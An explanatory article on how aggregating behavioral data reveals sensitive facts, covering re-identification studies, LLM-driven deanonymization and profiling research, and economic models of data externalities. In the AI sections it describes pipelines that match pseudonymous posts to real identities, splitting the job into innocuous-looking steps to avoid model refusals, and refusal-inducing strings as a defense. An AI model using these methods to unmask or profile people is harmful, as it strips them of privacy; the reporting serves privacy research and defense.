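# Information asymmetry when AI systems aggregate fine-grained behavioral data

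## How can many harmless facts add up to a revealing one?

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a transaction knows something relevant that the other does not. Often this is a single fact, such as a house seller's knowledge of damp. But a party can also collect many small records of what people do and infer a conclusion that appears in none of them. The records come from phones, payment cards and websites, and AI systems now do much of the reading and matching. The people on the other side may not know that the conclusion exists.

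Phone records show how ordinary facts can become revealing in combination. *MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2014) describes a study in which 546 volunteers, starting in November 2013, ran an app that sent researchers their call logs but not the content of their calls. The researchers looked up the numbers in the public Yelp and Google Places directories and identified 18% of them. One volunteer had long conversations with cardiologists at a large hospital, a brief one with a medical laboratory, some incoming calls from a pharmacy, and a few short calls to the hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Many healthy people have calls with a laboratory or a pharmacy, but all four kinds of calls together pointed to a heart condition, and the researchers found public information that supported this. The hotline calls provided much of the evidence, since few people without the device have a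 reason to make them. A cruder guess was less reliable. For 15 volunteers who had both phoned a religious organization and stated their religious status on Facebook, the researchers assumed that each belonged to the faith they called most, and were right about 11.

Call logs are *behavioral data*, records of what people do, such as purchases, movements, clicks, searches and posts, often at the level of single events. *Aggregation* means combining many records, from one source or several, to support a conclusion that no single record supports. The conclusion is an *inference*, meaning that the analyst derived it from the data rather than finding it recorded there. The *mosaic effect* is the fact that harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive or valuable when combined. (Three separate US legal ideas, in securities law, search-and-seizure law and secrecy law, have the similar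 name "mosaic theory".) Wang illustrates the effect in *Network Harms*, a 2024 comment in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, by pointing out that millions of people may share a birthday, but far fewer of them also have a dog, a red car and two kids.

A party's *informational advantage* is the money or power it gains from knowing or inferring more than others. The other side can lose by taking a bad deal, or through *adverse selection*, in which one party's better knowledge makes the other wary of dealing at all. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110. If nobody knows more than the dealer, the dealer can buy and sell at $100. Now suppose one trader in five knows the true value and the rest buy or sell at random. If the share is worth $110, six orders in ten will be purchases; if it is worth $90, four in ten will be. A purchase is therefore mild evidence of the higher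 value, and a dealer who wants to break even must sell at $102 and buy at $98. Uninformed traders then lose an average of $2 on every trade. As the proportion of informed traders grows, the gap between the two prices widens and some of the others stop trading.

### Adding up weak clues

A purchase order in that market is 1.5 times as likely if the share is worth $110 as if it is worth $90. One such clue is close to useless alone. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, each independent clue of that strength multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5. A claim that is probably false might start at odds of 1 to 100.

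| Independent clues | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 100 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 11 to 100 | 10% |
| 12 | 130 to 100 | 56% |
| 20 | 3,325 to 100 | 97% |

The first clue raises the probability of the claim by half a percentage point. Someone who judges that disclosure harmless is right, and would be right about the next one too. After six clues, the odds are still nine to one against the claim, but fourteen more make it nearly certain.

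An analyst is unlikely to find twenty clues that all point one way, though. Suppose that 60% of the people for whom the claim is true show a given sign, and 40% of everyone else. Someone for whom it is true will show about twelve of twenty such signs and lack eight, and each missing sign divides the odds by the same 1.5. The net gain is four clues, which leaves the probability near 5%. An analyst needs to check about a hundred such signs per person for a net gain of twenty. A program with access to card payments and phone logs might check that many for each of a million people, which no investigator could do by hand.

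The middle of the table also warrants some suspicion. An analyst who acts on every claim that reaches 56% will be wrong about 44 people in a hundred. Whether that matters depends on what happens to those people, and an advertiser can easily tolerate the errors.

### When clues share an error

Multiplying the odds is valid only if the clues are independent of one another, given whether the claim is true or false. The volunteer who phoned the cardiologists, the laboratory and the pharmacy could have been arranging care for a parent. That would explain several calls at once, so an analyst who multiplied by 1.5 for each would be counting the same fact several times.

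The damage is easiest to measure with estimates of a quantity. Take *n* signals of a retailer's monthly sales, each with an error of variance s² (the average squared size of the error). If the errors are independent, the average of the signals has variance s²/n, which shrinks toward zero as signals accumulate. Now let any two of the errors have correlation *r*. The sum of the errors then contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s², and dividing by n² gives

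variance of the average = s²/n + (1 − 1/n) · r · s²

As n grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second rises toward r·s², so their sum approaches a floor of r·s². At r = 0.1 that floor is a tenth of s², the same value that ten independent signals would give. At this correlation, ten signals are equivalent to about five independent ones, a hundred to about nine, and a thousand to just under ten.

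A correlation of 0.1 is small, and real sources are often more strongly correlated. If all the card payments in a dataset come from one bank, every estimate is skewed toward that bank's customers, who may be younger or richer than the retailer's shoppers. More payments from the same bank don't correct this. A count of cars in the retailer's parking lots has different sources of error, such as bad weather or shoppers who come by bus, so adding a modest amount of this data can help more than adding many more card payments. An analyst can also lower the error floor by measuring the shared error, say by comparing the bank's customers with the census, and subtracting it.

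### Why a few facts single out one person

Identifying someone takes less information than one might expect. Information can be measured in bits, each of which cuts a list of candidates in half. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. A person's sex gives about one bit. A birth date, out of the 36,500 days in a century, gives about 15, and a five-digit US ZIP code, out of some 33,000, gives about 15 more. Together they give about 31 bits, and singling out one of the 248 million Americans alive in 1990 takes only 28.

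*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) shows how a few ordinary facts can identify people in medical records that omit their names. Most US states collected records of hospital stays, and many gave them to researchers or sold them to industry. The records included diagnoses, postal codes, birth dates and sex, but no names. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, postal code, birth date and sex. With 365 birthdays, 100 birth years, two sexes and five postal codes, there were 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters, so most voters probably had a unique one. Matching the two files on these three fields would attach names to diagnoses. This is *re-identification*, linking data without a name back to the person it describes. Sweeney estimated from census tables that the three fields likely made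 87% of Americans unique. The figure was 53% with town in place of postal code, and 18% with county.

Sweeney's 87% is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation with a published method and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's procedure, but he suspected that it came from the 1990 census files, which gave ages by postal code only in five-year bands. If the population were spread evenly over all the combinations, about nine in ten people would be unique, but the real share is lower because people are concentrated in large postal codes and college towns. The older figure still circulates, and Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) repeat it in the opening paragraph of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

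In Golle's tables, replacing the full birth date with the year of birth reduces the share of unique people from 63% to 0.2%. This kind of blurring works well when a record has three columns, but badly on behavioral data, where a record may have thousands.

Netflix published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Singling out one of those records takes 19 bits of information, which a few ratings can supply. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that an attacker who knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings could usually find the whole record, even with dates off by two weeks and some entries wrong. A single rating reveals little, because hundreds of other subscribers share it unless the film is among the rarest. But people tend to watch some obscure films, and almost nobody shares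 the same handful of them. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the file was even similar. Narayanan and Shmatikov used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to identify the records of known users, which also revealed those users' apparent political leanings.

Sweeney could list in advance the columns that might identify someone, but Narayanan and Shmatikov could not, because anything an attacker knows about a target becomes an identifier for that target. Hayes (2014) noted in *American Scientist* that a few companies track people from site to site by details such as the list of fonts in their web browsers.

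People's movements are as distinctive as their tastes. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a phone dataset. Critics objected that this share would fall sharply in a dataset the size of a country, where it is easier to find people with similar movements. One of them, Khaled El Emam, put the share at about 1% for a dataset of some 20 million people.

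*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) reports that four points, each a place and time recorded to about a square kilometer and an hour, singled out 98% of a million people. The share fell only slowly as the researchers added people, and a statistical model that reproduced this decline extrapolated to 93% for a population of 60 million. They could prove only lower bounds of 22% with four points and 87% with five, assuming that people move independently of one another. El Emam's method, which treats everyone as either unique or identical to one other person, was less accurate. It predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million people, but the true figure was about 70%.

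The 95% figure does not hold everywhere. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* analyzes phone data from the Chinese city of Shenzhen and finds that four points single out nearly 75% of people, while additional points raise the share to no more than about 80%. People who seldom call leave fewer records, and only 37% of Shenzhen's mobile users called frequently, compared with 80% in the United States.

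### What AI adds

The attacks on hospital records and film ratings needed tables with columns that meant the same thing in both datasets. Much of what people leave behind is prose, such as forum posts, reviews and complaints about a commute. Until recently, a person had to read two sets of text closely to connect them, and the result rarely justified the effort. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text, can now do this reading.

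Lermen and colleagues match a person's posts to a profile in four steps. A model first extracts anything from the posts that might identify the writer, such as a profession, a city, a hobby or a habit of never using capital letters. Software then turns that summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and searches thousands or millions of candidate profiles for the nearest ones. This lets the method link records that share no common key. Next, a stronger model compares the nearest candidates and picks the most likely one. Finally, a model assigns the match a confidence score, so that the attacker can discard doubtful matches. A stricter cutoff raises *precision*, the share of guesses that are right, and lowers *recall*, the share of all true matches that the attacker finds.

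Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 per profile on a version of the system that searched the open web on its own. They say a good investigator would recognize the same signals, but the system's lower price makes more people worth investigating. If an investigator needs three hours at $50 an hour, only people whose identity is worth more than $150 to somebody have much to fear. At $4, a landlord's applicants or the members of a support group could be worth investigating too. The test profiles came largely from people who had openly linked their own accounts, and the researchers concede that such people are easier to identify than most who use a pseudonym.

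Reading text also adds sources whose errors differ from those in payment or location data, which reduces the correlation between errors that limits how much aggregation can reveal. But if one model reads every source, it may misread them all in the same way, so clues that look independent would share the same error.

### More people, or more about each person

An analyst can add data in two directions, by observing more people or by learning more about each one. Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, treats them separately: *n* is the number of people observed, and *k* is "algorithmic capital", a firm's capacity to draw information out of each observation. In the simplest version a firm wants to predict some outcome that varies across people with variance σ². It observes one characteristic of each person, which accounts for a share S of the variation, and S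 rises with k. The firm does not know beforehand how the characteristic relates to the outcome. It has to learn that from n past cases. The value of those cases is the amount by which they reduce the average squared error of prediction, and for large n it comes to

V = S · σ² × 1 / (1 + (1/n)(1/S − 1))

The first part, S·σ², is the most that anyone could gain from the characteristic. The fraction after it is the share of that gain the firm has learned to get, and it approaches 1 as n grows.

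If a weak characteristic explains 1% of the variation, the firm captures half of the available value with 99 past cases, 90% with 900, and 99% with 9,900. Adding everyone else on Earth would capture only the remaining 1%. A better analysis of the same 9,900 cases that raised S from 1% to 2% would double the value. Adding more people therefore brings diminishing returns. V, however, rises faster than S because each new fact about a person helps to make sense of the others, which is the mosaic effect.

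The two directions also affect each other. As long as n is below 1 + (1/S)(2/S − 3), a higher S makes each additional case more valuable, so the firm wants both. Above that point, a higher S makes additional cases less valuable, and the firm can trade one for the other. The threshold is about 19,700 cases for a characteristic that explains 1% of the variation and 171 for one that explains 10%. These figures assume a single characteristic, and real prediction problems with hundreds of them need far more data. The direction of the argument still holds, however, and Colla Rizzi concludes from it that a firm with a huge stock of data can lose ground to a rival with better methods, and that forcing the firm to share its data helps rivals most while both quantities are still small.

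The model treats past cases as independent of each other, so it doesn't represent the bank whose customers are all unusual in the same way, and in practice the returns may flatten sooner. A more awkward problem is that k covers two different things. A firm can raise S by obtaining another fact about each person or by making better use of the facts it has, and a rule that forces firms to share data addresses only the first.

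### Access, analysis and power to act

An informational advantage can come from access to data, the ability to analyze it, or the power to act on the result. People often confuse these sources, which have different remedies.

People can sometimes buy access to revealing data. In July 2021 a senior Catholic Church official in the United States resigned after a Catholic news site bought his phone's location data from a data broker, a firm that trades in information about people with whom it has no direct dealings. The data exposed his visits to gay bars and his use of the dating app Grindr. Once the site had the records, the analysis took little skill. Wang, who recounts the case, adds that people often do not know that anyone collects their data, let alone sells it. A buyer can also combine data from several brokers, so the harm one broker does depends partly on what the others sell.

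Anybody could download the Netflix ratings, so Narayanan and Shmatikov's advantage was their method. That kind of advantage lasts until somebody publishes the method or a machine makes it easy to use.

Power to act is the ability to turn a conclusion into a consequence for someone, by setting a price, refusing a loan or making an arrest. The war between the United States and Iran provides an example. In August 2026, *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* (Slayton, 2026) described a Sky News investigation which found that more than 1,300 users of the fitness app Strava had logged workouts at military sites in the Middle East. Iran later attacked many of these sites. At Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, 76% of the runs began or ended at the same block of housing, according to Red Star News' *76%跑步轨迹与伊朗轰炸点重合 8年前漏洞暴露美军坐标* (2026). An Iranian strike on the base's housing in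 July killed three soldiers. The workouts were public and free to access, and a newsroom was able to analyze them. Giving everyone the same data would not have helped the soldiers, because everyone already had it and Iran could act on it with missiles.

Whether Iran used the workouts is disputed. Iran has not confirmed it, and in the Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech*, a US official rejects "any claim suggesting data tracking played a significant role in attacks". However, Satter (2026), in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*, writes that military officials had received reports of adversaries targeting US forces with commercially available location data, a broader category than data from one fitness app. The barracks of a large, well-known base also appear in satellite images. The runs revealed where people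 slept and when they exercised, but nobody outside Iran's armed forces can say whether the people choosing the targets needed that information.

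## What can AI work out about a person from ordinary data?

Ordinary data may record a runner's location directly, but an analyst usually has to infer a person's job, income or politics. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted private traits, including political views, from the pages that volunteers had liked on Facebook. They first had to train a statistical model on many users whose traits they knew, so that it could learn which likes went with which trait. A large language model has already learned much of this kind of information from training text about cities, jobs and habits. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that such models could use ordinary online posts to infer where people lived, what jobs they had and how much they earned.

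Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, give the example of a blogger who always gets stuck waiting for a hook turn on the way to work, complains that a shop charges more for size 34D, and used to watch *Twin Peaks* after school. The hook turn suggests Melbourne, which is known for them, the size suggests a woman, and the series, which began in 1990, suggests an age of 45 to 50.

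### Putting a name to an account

Naming the blogger is harder than guessing her city, because only one person among millions is the right answer. Lermen and colleagues first tested the version of their system that searches the web on its own, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. An AI model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames, and the search system then tried to identify the person. It named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct.

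Those users had not hidden their identities, but the researchers also tried the system on people who had some reason to expect anonymity. Anthropic, an AI company, had published transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect them. Of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the system named 11. The researchers checked the names by hand, accepted nine, and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted them, though they say they can't be certain of the nine. An earlier attack on the same transcripts had identified 6 of 24 scientists, about the same proportion, but it had to split the work into harmless-looking pieces so that the models would not refuse.

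These tests also rely on a search engine, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributes. The researchers therefore ran their four-stage method (extract clues, search for similar profiles, reason about the closest ones, calibrate the confidence of each match) on fixed sets of candidates. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles, it looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, an adaptation of the Netflix attack found 0.1% of the people. Searching by similarity of meaning found 4.4%, and having a model reason about the closest candidates raised this to 45.1%. All three methods used the same posts, so the gain came from better analysis. Having more candidates protected people only modestly. At 90% precision, the method found 68% of them among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

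The method did badly when there was little to read. One test covered 9,781 people who had posted both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller film forums. The researchers treated each person's posts in the two places as two accounts, and let the system use only the films people mentioned and their opinions of them. It matched 2.8% of the accounts at 99% precision, while the Netflix method matched none. Nearly half of these people had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of people with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. In another test, the researchers split whole comment histories into two halves with a year's gap between them, and the system matched about a third of people at 99% precision.

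The split accounts, like the openly linked ones, were probably easier to match than a person's official and secret accounts would be, because two halves of one account resemble each other more. Lermen and colleagues therefore warn that recall may be lower in practice, but argue that the system would be no more likely to name the wrong person. Even if they are right, precision would fall. If the Hacker News test had produced a third as many correct names and the same 25 wrong ones, a quarter of the names would have been wrong.

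Precision falls further when most of the targets have no account to find. The researchers calculate that if only one target in 10,000 has one, a version of their method would still find at least 9% of those accounts at 90% precision. That would require falsely matching no more than about one in a million of the targets without accounts. They tested 5,000 such targets, too few to distinguish an error rate of one in a million from one in 5,000. At one in 5,000, only about 4% of the matches would be right. The evidence that the method works is therefore strong when the attacker knows that the target's account is among those being searched, but weak when the attacker searches for a whole population without knowing who has an account.

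### From a name to a profile

An attacker can also start with a name and look for more information about that person. Chen and colleagues built an *AI analyst*, an AI system that gathers and interprets information to produce forecasts or profiles, with or without a human in charge. Theirs starts with a person's full name and employer, searches the web, keeps whatever seems to be about that person, and uses each new fact to choose the next search.

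The facts an AI system can find about a person fall into three tiers. The top tier holds facts that a keyword search turns up, such as an email address. The middle tier holds facts that a single source implies without stating, such as a blogger's city. The deepest tier holds conclusions that emerge only when the system combines several sources, which is called the mosaic effect. In one case, a volunteer ran a public social media account about hobbies. The posts came from cafés around the volunteer's workplace in one city, from a second city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. An AI analyst worked out the weekly commute, the location of the family home, and roughly how much money the volunteer had to spend. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed all of it.

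Chen and colleagues tested the system on two groups of 30 people, who had all consented. The first group were lead authors from a computer science conference, and the researchers checked every fact about them by hand. The most accurate version of the system found 96 facts per person, and 93% were right. Human experts took 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct. The second group were volunteers of various ages and occupations, who checked the facts about themselves. The system found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them.

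The researchers report over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for less than $3, but their cost figure is for a version that took 21 minutes. The version that scored 92% with the volunteers had scored only 79% with the conference authors. The volunteers may have known better than the researchers what was true, but they may also have been more forgiving, since a vague remark about someone's interests is easy to agree with. Only 70% of the web pages the system collected on the volunteers passed the same check. A profile with 92% accuracy also contains five or six errors, and a stranger can't tell which facts are wrong.

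About half of the participants were scholars, whose work leaves a large public record, so Chen and colleagues describe their results as a possible upper bound. Studies of this kind are still few and small. Mireshghallah and Li (*Position*, 2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences. Fewer than 8% covered inferring personal attributes, aggregating public facts, or leaks through AI agents. Most of the rest covered the narrower problem of models memorizing their training data.

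### Good at jobs, bad at wages

How accurately a model can infer personal details depends heavily on which details it is looking for. For *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented more than 500 social media users to avoid the ethical problem of profiling real people. A chain of AI models gave each user twelve attributes, then wrote posts and drew pictures to match. Six other models tried to infer the attributes, and two AI judges scored their answers from 0 to 100.

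With text and pictures together, the six models scored between 67 and 78 on occupation, 45 and 59 on religious belief, and 38 and 56 on location. None reached 6 on income. Adding pictures raised the scores on sex from between 4 and 43 with text alone to between 77 and nearly 100. It made most of the models slightly worse on hobbies, which people tend to write about.

Twenty graduate students tried a sample of the same profiles and could use search engines and AI models. They scored zero on income and 55 on occupation, where the best model scored 92. But they did as well as the best model on location and better than any model on education. They took about eight hours in total, while the models took between one and a little over three hours.

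A benchmark made this way can only test whether one model finds the clues that another put in, and invented posts may mention jobs much more often than pay. Results differ in other tests. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model inferred income correctly for 74% of a set of Reddit-style posts, but the answer was one of a few income levels, which is easier to get right than a precise figure. The same accuracy would be remarkable for a person's home town, where a random guess is almost always wrong. Whether AI can infer income therefore depends on how exact the answer has to be.

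### Can everything reveal everything?

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) dispute the conclusion some privacy scholars have drawn from results like these, that AI can infer "everything from everything". If it could, laws that give special protection to sensitive data, such as health or religion, would be pointless, because anyone could derive the protected facts from unprotected data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that many famous demonstrations appear to succeed only because of *conceptual overfitting*, in which developers force a complicated concept to fit whatever data is convenient, even if that data represents the concept poorly or has little to do with it.

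Engelmann and Nissenbaum discuss a well-known study that claimed to find markers of depression in photographs on social media. The study's researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, labeled them "depressed" or "healthy" by their answers, and trained a model to tell the two groups apart by the colors in their photographs. Engelmann and Nissenbaum see shortcuts at three stages of this kind of work. Developers choose data because it is easy to get. They take the labels from a questionnaire, which clinicians use only alongside interviews, medical history and examinations. They then measure accuracy as agreement with those labels, so even a perfect score would show only that the model could predict a questionnaire result.

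Inferences become less reliable when one rests on another, a practice Engelmann and Nissenbaum call proxy hopping. Some systems use a phone's motion sensor to infer that its owner is walking, then infer how the owner feels from the way they walk. If each step is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, both steps are right only 64% of the time.

Accuracy scores also mean little without a comparison. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask whether anyone should say that a model works if it can tell Democrats from Republicans by their faces with 72% accuracy. A coin toss would get 50% if the two groups were the same size. Predicting rare conditions is harder still. If one person in twenty has a condition, and a model is right about 80% of people with it and 80% of people without it, about five out of six people the model flags will not have the condition.

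This argument is persuasive about depression and emotion, where people disagree about what would count as a right answer. It is weaker where outcomes can be counted. Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that American insurers often set premiums partly by credit score, relying on a correlation they can barely explain. But an insurer needs only to forecast claims, and a good forecast is just as profitable without an explanation. The objection also does not apply to identity, home city or employer, which all have correct answers that someone can look up.

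A wrong inference can still do harm. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had made from their past conversations. The users were more often curious than upset, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it went beyond the use they had expected. Engelmann and Nissenbaum think that data categories alone don't protect people well enough. They would also consider who receives the information and for what purpose, an approach known as contextual integrity.

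### Predicting what happens next

Predicting a person's future is different from inferring a fact that already exists. The standard reference is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 teams data from a long-running study of American families and asked them to predict six outcomes, including evictions and layoffs, for families whose results they had held back. The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple model with a few variables. Part of the difficulty was that some of the events were rare. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 21% of the families in the training data had experienced a layoff, but only 6% an eviction.

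The explanation might have been poor data or weak methods. A team that included Salganik later set up a much more favorable test. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. One dataset was a survey of 1,382 people. The other was government records on the whole population of that age, including their families, incomes, homes and social networks. The table gives the best result from each dataset. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, and 1 is perfect.

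| | Survey | Government records |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 1,382 | about 6 million |
| Precision | 91% | 55% |
| Recall | 66% | 64% |
| F1 score | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated highest possible F1 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because 22% of the people in the survey had a child, compared with only 15% of those in the records. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey score fell to 0.63, but the survey model still did better when they tried both models on the same people. The survey had asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model using only that variable scored 0.64, more than most of the submitted models achieved with the whole survey. Without it, performance dropped sharply, and nothing else in the survey made up the difference. In this case, people knew something about their own plans that millions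 of records did not reveal.

A language model and another neural network, both adapted to read life histories, scored 0.57 on the government records, just below an older method based on decision trees. Adding people beyond about 100,000 barely improved the results, as one would expect when a dataset gains people rather than more information about each person. The five best models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

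Some of the remaining error is chance. Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceilings in the table by simulating differences in how long couples take to conceive, failed pregnancies and failed contraception. The best models score well below those ceilings, so chance in reproduction explains only part of the gap. Missing data, imperfect methods and other kinds of luck make up the rest. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for such causes by interviewing 40 families from a study that had followed them for decades. They suspect their findings also apply to predictions about other people.

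In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the lives of about 65,000 Germans as sequences of events, such as finishing school, marrying or falling ill, and trained a language model to continue them. It predicted the next type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, and both the event and the person's age at the time 35.3% of the time. The best older method scored 58.2% and 15.0%, so the improvement is mostly in timing. Some events also come in a predictable order. The model learned, for example, that the end of military service nearly always follows its start. It had more difficulty predicting when a specified future event would happen, and was off by 4.2 years on average.

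The other result comes from *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025), which used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Models reading the essays predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessment did, or better. Education is a long-term outcome, but an essay shows some of the skills that schools reward. It is unclear whether the result would hold for people at school today.

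AI is best at inferring things that are already true and that the person, or someone else, mentions repeatedly. It is most reliable at identifying people who have written a great deal, and it infers occupation almost as well. Location is less certain from posts alone, but knowing even the city greatly narrows a search. Moods, illnesses and beliefs are harder to infer, partly because researchers often lack reliable data to test a model against. Forecasts of what will happen to someone over several years can be much more accurate than chance and still be wrong about many people.

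### What rewriting can hide

Careful editing best disrupts the most reliable of these inferences. Shen and colleagues built a tool that identifies what a writer is trying to communicate, then rewrites the text to remove clues that don't serve that purpose. They then tested how well a separate model could infer eight attributes from the posts before and after rewriting.

| Attribute | Correct from the original text | Correct after rewriting |
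|---|---|---|
| Location | 59% | 10% |
| Place of birth | 55% | 10% |
| Occupation | 57% | 20% |
| Marital status | 76% | 34% |
| Education | 77% | 54% |
| Age | 50% | 40% |
| Sex | 89% | 73% |
| Income level | 74% | 75% |

The average across the eight fell from 65% to 35%. Commercial masking software, which blanks out names, places and similar details, brought it down to 41% but made the posts hard to read. Rewriting can remove the mention of a street or an employer, which leaves an attacker with thousands of possible answers. Sex and income level have only a few possible answers, so an attacker can often guess right without any clues, and small hints remain throughout a text. For sex, the tool removed about two-fifths of what the posts gave away beyond the 50% accuracy of a coin toss.

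Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, found something similar with a tool that identifies the words a model relies on and rewrites them. On two sets of invented posts, the tool cut the accuracy of commercial models from 57–71% to 24–42%. The researchers also tried ending posts with a short string of text, chosen by trial and error to make a model refuse to answer. Together, the string and the rewriting brought accuracy below 5% on four openly available models. Choosing the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which the commercial models tested did not provide. Strings chosen for one model also worked to some extent on related ones, but an attacker who notices the string can delete it.

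Cruder attempts to make AI systems refuse have had little effect. Chen and colleagues instructed the models inside their AI analyst to turn down privacy-related tasks, but the models almost never did. The highest refusal rate was 7%, for one model at one stage of the process. Planting instructions for AI systems on a person's own web page disrupted at most 0.23% of attempts. Lermen and colleagues are also pessimistic, because an attacker can split the job into summarizing, searching and ranking, which people routinely ask these models to do. They suggest that websites limit automated collection and bulk downloads of posts, but did not test how much this would help.

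Some redaction does seem to work. Lermen and colleagues cite research by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which models that often identified people from Wikipedia text struggled with anonymized court decisions. The scientists in the interviews described projects they had also published, so their answers could be matched to work on the web. That may not be possible for a private lawsuit.

These tools work only on text that a person still controls. Much of what Chen and colleagues' system found came from universities and academic sites. Three-quarters of the volunteers discovered information about themselves that others had published without their consent, and all of them said it was out of their control.

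## Why does withholding your own data not keep you unknown?

People resemble their relatives, friends and neighbors, so a company that knows enough about those people can make good guesses about someone who reveals nothing. Economists call this a *data externality*, the effect of one person's data on what others can learn about someone else.

Suppose a platform wants to estimate how much each of two sisters spends in a year, and the two amounts have a correlation of 0.8. The younger sister sells the platform her spending records. The share of the variance in one quantity that another explains is the square of their correlation, so her records remove 0.8², or 64%, of the platform's uncertainty about the older sister's spending, measured as variance. The typical error is the square root of the variance and falls by only 40%, so the estimate is much better but still not exact. Although the older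 sister has disclosed nothing, she has only 36% of her privacy left to protect. If she would have wanted $100 to give up all of it, and she values every part equally, she should now accept anything over $36.

Once the older sister sells, the younger one's refusal would also protect only $36 worth of privacy, because the platform can learn 64% of what it wants to know about her from the older one's records. Both sisters care about privacy as much as before, but a platform that can persuade each that the other will sell can offer them $36 each and pay $72 in total, although either set of records alone would have cost $100.

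### Why people sell cheaply what they value

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, build this into a model of a market with one platform and any number of users. Each user has a trait that the platform wants to predict, and data that reveal the trait with some noise. The platform first offers each user a price, take it or leave it. The users then decide at the same moment whether to sell. The platform earns one unit of money for every unit of variance it removes from its estimates, and user *i* loses v units for each unit it removes from the estimate of *i*, no matter whose data removed it. In equilibrium, the platform pays user *i* just enough to make selling and refusing equally attractive:

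price = v × (variance removed if *i* sells − variance removed if *i* refuses)

The second term in the brackets is the data externality. As more people sell, it rises and the price falls, because their data already contain part of the information *i* could sell.

Suppose two users' traits have a correlation of 0.8, and v, the variance of each trait and the variance of the noise are all 1. If the other user refuses to sell, a user's own data remove half the variance, and the price is 0.50. If the other user sells, that sale alone removes 0.32. The user's own data then raise the total to about 0.60, so the price drops to 0.28. The price falls less steeply than it does for the sisters because noisy records leave more for a second set to add. Above a correlation of about 0.85, the platform pays less in total for both users' data than it would for one user's alone.

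If users' traits were uncorrelated, those with v below 1 would sell their data and the rest would keep it. This would be efficient, because data would be sold only when it was worth more to the platform than to the user. At a correlation of 0.8, though, the platform buys from both users as long as v is below about 2.2. At v = 2, both users agree to sell, even though together they lose privacy worth 2.38 and receive only 1.10. The platform earns 1.19 before paying them, which is less than the value of the privacy lost, so the sale reduces total value.

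Much weaker correlations can do similar damage when people differ in how much they value privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two communities of ten people, one where v, the value placed on privacy, is 0.9 and another where it is higher. By their formula, if v is 5 in the second community, a correlation of 0.08 between members of different communities is enough for the market as a whole to do more harm than good. The first community always sells its data, and the second loses privacy whether it sells or not.

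This offers an explanation for the *privacy paradox*, the observation that people say they value privacy but give up their data for very little. A low price reflects only the privacy a person could still protect by refusing to share, so regulators can't use it to judge what privacy is worth. Competition doesn't necessarily raise welfare. Some users may split up between two competing platforms to avoid being predictable from one another's data. This raises the price of data, but those users lose the benefits of sharing one network.

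The result depends on what people expect of each other. At any price between 0.28 and 0.50, it is also an equilibrium for both users in the example to refuse to sell their data, but Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers. Two sisters who trusted each other to refuse would do better.

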